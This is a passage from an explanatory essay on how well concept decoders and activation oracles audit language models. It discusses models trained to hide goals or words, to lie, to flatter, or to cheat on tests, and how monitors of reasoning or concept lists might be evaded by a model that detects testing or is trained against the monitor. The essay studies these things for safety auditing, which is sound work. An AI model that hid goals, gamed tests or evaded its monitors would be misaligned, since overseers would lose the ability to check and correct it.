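- In another test, the subject model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a key fact. The oracle received activations from phrases such as "No, because it's a", which were identical in both cases. It gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing fact.
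- When the oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its mind, about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. That fell to about 5% after the researchers removed the cases that another model could solve from the preceding text.

The oracles did better at detecting artificial changes to the activations. When the researchers added a "pirate" direction so weakly that the text hardly changed, the oracle still detected it. The PCD's most convincing result also comes from a test with artificial changes, so it may not predict how well a PCD would do on states that arise naturally.

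PCDs are probably prone to text inversion too, because their pretraining also rewards information about nearby words. The test with identical phrases would be worth repeating on them, since a decoder that depends on the subject model's state should change its answer when the state changes but the words stay the same.

Some of the bad results may be due to how the researchers scored the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) examined sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. The original oracle tended to output "No" whatever the question, so its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. Its AUC, the chance that a random sycophantic case gets a higher score than a random honest one, was 0.83.

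This doesn't fully answer the criticism, since the blog post also used AUC for its sycophancy test and found only 0.60. That test had 20 prompts and a different set-up, so neither figure shows how well oracles detect sycophancy in general. The PCD's hint test could have the opposite bias, towards "Yes". AUC would be a better measure there too if the test included prompts without hints.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, raising the average score on their eleven tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means chance. The largest single gain came from better questions, written so that the nearby text wouldn't give away the answer. Replacing web pages with text the subject model had written added only about 0.03. PCD pretraining also uses web pages, so the same change might not help it much.

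They also found a simple way to filter out made-up answers. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3% on the remaining cases, but only 19.4% of cases remained. The same filter would work with a PCD.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) later reported a more encouraging result. It tested an unreleased oracle from Transluce, the lab that built the PCD, on models that deny having a hidden goal. The oracle separated these lies from honest answers using only activations, with an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00. Unlike the PCD, it reads activations from every layer rather than one and has no sparse bottleneck.

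### Blind spots after finetuning

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it work less well on that model. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The table shows how often different oracles found the hidden word in models that gave clues and had trained only on the word game.

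| Where the oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Which words the oracles missed depended on which word they had trained on. When one model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and the differences were smaller.

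A simple classifier could still identify the missing word from the oracle's own activations near the last layer, but the oracle gave the word a low probability when it answered. Undoing the finetuning in layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability more than undoing it elsewhere.

One plausible reason is that the hidden word was present in every training activation. A constant signal doesn't help distinguish one training answer from another, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, and hidden goals may behave differently from hidden words.

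Nobody has tested PCDs for such blind spots. If the decoder had one and the encoder did not, an auditor could notice it by seeing "leaf" on the concept list and no leaf in the answer. But an encoder trained on the finetuned model might have the same blind spot, because it can list only 16 concepts per token and a concept that is always present gives the decoder no new information. "Leaf" would then be missing from the list too. It might be safer to train the PCD on the original model and apply it to the finetuned one, which worked best for the oracles.

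### The missing comparison

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have tested a PCD and an Activation Oracle on the same task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* retrained Activation Oracles, LatentQA and a third method on the same data and compared them with two methods that need no training. It did not include a PCD.

The closest comparison is Denamganaï's, between an oracle and a natural language autoencoder. Like a concept bottleneck, the autoencoder has to describe an activation without seeing the question. The oracle received one general request instead of a question tailored to the task. Monitors reading the oracle's answers were somewhat worse at picking out true statements than monitors reading the autoencoder's explanations, and no better at telling whether a hint had changed the model's answer. This suggests that an oracle loses much of its advantage when nobody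 knows what to ask. But the autoencoder's bottleneck is ordinary text, so the result may not hold for a list of concepts.

A comparison should also include methods that need no training. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) stores 26 million activations together with the text around them. Given a new activation, a language model agent looks up similar ones, guesses what they have in common, subtracts that direction and searches again. The agent found more of the main ideas in a passage than an Activation Oracle or an SAE-based method did. Between 24% and 31% of the concepts the oracle listed were near-duplicates of others on its list. The agent returns a direction for each concept it finds, so a person can check its work without relying on a trained decoder.

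The choice of layer could easily decide the outcome of a comparison between a PCD and an oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on the secret-word task. The oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with those from three quarters of the way through. The PCD reads Llama at about the halfway point. To attribute a difference between the two methods to the bottleneck, researchers would need to use the same subject model, training data and layers for both.

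## Tracing an answer back to its concepts

When a PCD's decoder gives a surprising answer, an auditor can look for the concepts behind it. The audit has four steps:

1. Ask the decoder about the subject model and pick out the claim that needs checking.
2. List the concepts that were active on the prompt, strongest first.
3. Read their descriptions.
4. Judge whether the descriptions support the claim.

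Suppose the decoder's answer is that the assistant takes the user for a child. Active concepts for homework and playgrounds would support this, while concepts about mortgages would cast doubt on it. The weak point is judging whether the concepts support the answer, because someone who already knows the answer can find support for it in many lists. A reader who expects maleness will find it in "Jeff" and "Luis". To guard against this, an auditor could give a colleague the concept lists for ten prompts and ask which list best fits the claim.

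Huang and colleagues carried out audits of this kind on two sets of prompts, one about refusals and one about decimal numbers.

### Refusals and legal liability

The 50 harmful requests ask Llama how to do things like rob a bank or counterfeit passports. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half of the answers cited legal liability, and a concept with a partly legal description was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases.

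Huang and colleagues count this agreement as independent evidence that Llama represents legal concerns, because a language model wrote the descriptions from web passages without access to the decoder's answers. But the descriptions and the answers depend on the same encoder, so both can be wrong if the encoder activates the concept for a reason unrelated to law.

The concept's full description covers full stops, circumstances of responsibility and references to future events, as well as legal or formal contexts. The full stop at the end of one prompt, "Give me instructions to build a bomb.", might be enough to activate the concept.

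The concept's presence also doesn't explain why only about half the answers mention liability. If that means 25 of the 50 prompts, at most two of the other 25 lacked the concept, so at least 23 had it and still led to an answer that didn't mention liability. The difference must come from the concept's strength, other concepts, or chance in the decoder's wording.

### How often the legal concept is active anyway

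The figure of 48 out of 50 means little until we know how often the concept is active on harmless prompts. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

P(concept active | legal concern) / P(concept active | no legal concern)

We assume for now that the refused requests involve a legal concern and that harmless prompts don't, so the numerator is 48/50, or 0.96. The table uses three made-up rates for harmless prompts. The last column is for an auditor who initially thinks a given prompt has a 20% chance of involving a legal concern.

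| Concept active on harmless prompts (hypothetical) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a legal concern, once the concept is active |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.07 | 21% |
| 50% | 1.92 | 32% |
| 10% | 9.6 | 71% |

If the rate is 90%, the auditor has learned almost nothing. Neither the December 2025 version of the paper nor Huang and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract reports the true rate. Measuring it would only require running the encoder on a few hundred ordinary requests.

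Even a low rate wouldn't show what the concept tracks, since nearly all of the 50 actions are crimes. Varying the prompts could distinguish between three possibilities, and the table shows when the concept should be active under each.

| Prompt | Liability as a reason to refuse | Legal subjects | Full stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for bomb instructions, with a full stop | Active | Active | Active |
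| The same request without the full stop | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "Explain how juries reach a verdict." | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "Describe a sunset." | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

### Dates and decimals

Llama often gets decimal comparisons wrong, such as answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues gave it a set of these comparisons and asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was representing. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Treating the numbers as dates would explain the mistake, since 11 September comes after 9 September.

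Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Meng and colleagues (2024), which found that neurons related to dates contributed to Llama's errors and that suppressing those neurons corrected the errors. This case is much stronger than the one about refusals, because the evidence that dates affect Llama's answers doesn't depend on the concept list or the decoder. Nobody has published a comparable result for legal liability.

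The decimal case still needs a base rate for how often date concepts are active when Llama compares decimals correctly. They may be just as active then, since "9.11" looks like a date. Four of the PCD paper's five authors had also worked on the earlier study, so they knew which explanation to look for. The case is a useful check that a PCD can recover a known cause, but it is weaker evidence of how an audit would go when nobody knows the cause.

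Counting any date-related concept as a match also makes chance matches more likely. Suppose 300 of the 32,768 concepts relate to dates. A 20-token prompt has 320 entries, and if the encoder filled them at random, about three would relate to dates, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%. Huang and colleagues counted only the most active concepts, which lowers this chance, but they don't report the cutoff.

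### Three links to test

An auditor who concludes that Llama refuses because of liability relies on three separate links, and agreement between an answer and a description doesn't establish any of them.

| Link | How it could fail in the refusal case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| From the subject model's behaviour to the active concept | Llama represents legal matters but refuses for other reasons | Change the concept inside Llama and watch its behaviour |
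| From the concept to the decoder's answer | The decoder would mention liability without the concept | Delete the concept from the list and ask again |
| From the description to the concept | The concept is active because of the full stop | Check the description on new text |

### Changing the concept inside the subject model

To test whether Llama uses the legal concept, an auditor could remove its direction at layer 15 and let Llama continue. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

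a − (w · a) w

and its dot product with w is zero. If Llama still refused all 50 requests, the direction would probably not be necessary for refusing. If Llama began to comply, the auditor would have to compare this with the effect of removing other directions of similar strength, since any damage to an activation can disrupt behaviour.

This test is awkward to run on a PCD. The concept's row in W_enc is good for detecting the concept, but it may not be what Llama's later layers respond to. The concept's column in W_emb doesn't help either, because it is suited to the decoder's layer 0. An SAE has a direction for writing each concept back into the subject model's activations, and an auditor can add or remove that direction. With a PCD, the auditor might have to use the difference between the average activation when the concept is active and the average when it isn't.

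Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, ran this kind of test with a text bottleneck. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's explanation of the activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, with cheese in place of carrots, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference, Δ, to Claude's activation h:

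h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the edit. With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The successes are good evidence that the explanation captured something Claude uses to plan the rhyme. The failures are harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the conversion from text. An auditor who removed the legal concept and saw no change would face the same uncertainty.

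### Deleting a concept and asking again

It is easier to test whether the decoder's answer depends on a concept, because the subject model doesn't have to run again. If concept i has strength s at some token, deleting it changes the decoder's input to

a′ − s × (column i of W_emb)

In the toy encoder described earlier, the input for the first token was 3 × (0, 2) + 4 × (2, −1) = (8, 2). Deleting concept 3 removes the second term and leaves (0, 6).

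For the refusals, an auditor would delete the legal concept at every token where it is active, ask the question many times, and count how many answers still mention liability. Deleting other concepts of similar strength would provide a control. Huang and colleagues do not report a test like this.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are unreliable for two reasons. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts. If three of a PCD's active concepts relate to law, deleting one leaves the decoder with the other two. The edited input may also be unlike anything the network normally receives, which makes the network's behavior unpredictable. An auditor could reduce this problem by rewording the prompt until the legal concept is no longer active, although other concepts would change too.

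Kumar and Ahuja prefer to measure how well a simple rule predicts the model's output from the explanation. Their measure, SURF, applies to image classifiers. It multiplies each concept's score by the importance the explanation gives it, sums the results for each class, and compares the totals with the model's outputs. They require a simple rule because it stands for the reasoning a person has to do. If the rule is complicated, a person who understands every concept still won't know how the model reached its output.

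A test of SURF and two older measures used explanations that had been made partly or wholly random. One of the older measures still gave a perfect score when the importances were random. In one version of the other, the reconstructed output matched the model's top class 9.0% of the time with a perfect explanation and 97.6% with a random one. Under SURF, random importances reduced the rank correlation with the model's outputs from 1.00 to 0.13.

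A PCD does badly by this standard because a decoder with eight billion parameters connects its concept list to the answer. An auditor could still try to predict the decoder's answers from a few strong concepts. In the refusal case, the presence of the legal concept would not help predict which answers mention liability, because that concept is nearly always present.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that makes the link from concept to output explicit. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal vector h into three parts:

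h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for labeled concepts, û is the same kind of sum for unlabeled concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Because these parts add up, an auditor can calculate how much each concept contributed to the choice of a word, and how much came from parts without labels. The calculation covers only the last step and doesn't show why a concept became active. The method also requires a model built this way, whereas a PCD can be trained for an existing model.

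### Checking a description on new text

An auditor could test whether "legal contexts" belongs in the description by collecting recipes and weather reports with many full stops, and legal text with the full stops removed. If the concept were as active on the recipes as on ordinary contracts, the legal part of the description would be misleading.

A description can also be right for one kind of text and wrong for another. The PCD's descriptions come from web pages, while auditors apply them to requests from users. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, analyse the same problem in CBMs that learn concepts from one set of images and use them on another. They adapt a known bound:

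error on the new images ≤ error on the concept images + ½ d + Ω + λ

The term d measures how different the two sets of images are, Ω accounts for the limited amount of data, and λ is the lowest combined error that one detector can achieve on both sets. If the concept means the same thing in both sets, λ is close to zero, so d matters most. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart.

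The bound applies to trained concept detectors, but an auditor could use the same check. If a simple classifier easily distinguishes the activations for web pages from those for harmful requests, a good description score on web pages is a weak guarantee for harmful requests. A large difference is only a warning, because the bound limits the error without predicting its size.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a labeller that always marks "clouds" along with "sky" trains the detector to confuse them. Descriptions could go wrong in a similar way. If a concept's most active passages are nearly all contracts, then legal content and a formal style always appear together, and the model that writes the description has no basis for deciding which one activates the concept.

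### What the decoder knows by itself

An answer can depend on a concept even when most of its content comes from the decoder. The PCD's decoder started as a copy of Llama, which learned from human text that companies worry about lawsuits. The decoder can easily produce "legal liability" from some hint of law and a question about whether the assistant is concerned about itself.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests how much decoders add from their own knowledge. It studies LatentQA decoders and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a second model without extra training. Earlier studies had tested such methods on facts like a country's currency or the company that makes a product. On six sets of questions about such facts, a LatentQA decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 0.64,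 the same as ordinary Llama given only the text. For Ministral-8B-Instruct, the ordinary model given only the text scored 0.68, and the decoder scored 0.61.

Li and colleagues tested whether text inversion could explain such results by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from the layer 15 activations. When Llama answered questions from the reconstructed text, it did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most of the six sets.

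They then finetuned subject models on biographies of invented people, so that a decoder couldn't already know the answers, and asked decoders about those people. In the original version, each person's attributes fit what the name suggests. A second version shuffled the attributes, and a third used made-up names and answers. The table shows accuracy on the person's country of origin, with Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model.

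| Biographies | Model given only the text | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Made-up names and answers | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder's advantage in the first row disappeared once the name no longer revealed the answer, so that row alone doesn't show that the decoder had read the subject model's knowledge. Li and colleagues think the decoder did better there because it had learned to answer briefly, while the other model's answers often ran past the length limit. When the subject model had learned the shuffled biographies, the decoders' answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones.

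Li and colleagues also reversed the set-up by training the decoder, instead of the subject model, on the made-up biographies. A decoder that output only information from the subject model would score zero, but the LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers could be guesses, since it had learned at most ten possible answers to each question.

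The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of failure than they appear. On a larger set of made-up biographies, a linear classifier trained on the subject model's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38, so the activations may not have contained the facts in an easily readable form. Li and colleagues also tested only models of about eight billion parameters.

They did not test a PCD. Its bottleneck may make the text harder to recover, but it doesn't remove the decoder's prior knowledge. For the refusals, the missing controls would be simple to run. One could ask the decoder the same question with concepts from a recipe request or with no concepts, and ask ordinary Llama the same question after giving it the text of the harmful request. If liability came up about half the time in each control, the decoder's original answers would be no evidence about why Llama refuses.

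A more demanding test would build on Li and colleagues' suggestion to use inputs to which the two models respond differently. Researchers could finetune a copy of Llama to refuse requests for an unusual reason, such as saving electricity, and then check whether an unchanged PCD outputs that reason.

### Whether concept lists help auditors

Even a tool that passes these tests is useful only if it helps someone reach the right conclusion. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. The hidden behaviour was a tendency to exploit flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Teams can combine tools in such games, so we can't tell from the three successes how much a concept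 list contributed.

People also can't replay the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing. The agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool before submitting ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

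| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's turns, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. In each, a second model generates a varied set of prompts. This step seems to matter a great deal, since the same techniques without this step did no better than chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

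SAEs did help in one case, with one of the models that criticised AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's active concepts included AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with Activation Oracles and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

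In another case, the agent had the right concept but didn't use it. The model it was investigating cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE listed a concept for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where evidence that is accurate when judged alone may not improve an investigation. They suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

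*AuditBench* didn't include a PCD. Its SAE tool showed the agent concepts from 50 fixed, general prompts, whereas a PCD's auditor starts from a surprising answer and looks up the concepts for the prompt that produced it. Starting from an answer narrows the search, which might help when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. But it might also mislead the auditor if the decoder made the answer up. Agents with the honesty tool had this problem, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

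Text bottlenecks have already been used in a real audit. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the natural language autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". Following up on the explanations, they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

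The explanation was useful there because it pointed to something the researchers could check independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Someone auditing a PCD might trust a concept more if it is active at several tokens, though nobody has tested this for PCDs.

### Concept bottlenecks in safety cases

Concept bottlenecks might also support a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases rely on a model's written reasoning. If a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch it. A concept list might be harder for a model to manipulate, because a model that detects a test can probably change its wording more easily than its activations.

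The comparison works only up to a point, since the subject model can act without the PCD's list. A safety case therefore couldn't claim that every harmful plan has to pass through the list. It would need a statistical claim, such as "when this model is about to give bomb-making instructions, at least one of these twenty concepts is active 99.9% of the time". To defend a claim like that, a developer would need several kinds of evidence:

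- Tests on models with known hidden behaviours, made in different ways. Across all the tools in *AuditBench*, average success was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so results from one type can be badly misleading.
- Enough test cases. If a detector misses nothing in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. Fifty perfect results would leave room for a miss rate of about 6%, and ruling out more than 0.1% would take about 3,000.
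- A false-alarm rate. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the concepts are wrongly active in 1% of the others, reviewers will see about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.
- Interventions on the subject model that tie the concepts to the behaviour. If the case also relies on the decoder's answers, it needs deletion tests and the controls for the decoder's own knowledge.
- New tests after every update. The developer would also have to avoid training the model against the list, since penalising the listed concepts could teach the model to represent the same plan in directions that the encoder misses.

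Published results for the PCD fall far short of this standard. The PCD named the harmful action 50% of the time on the dream jailbreak, where it had its clearest lead over other methods.
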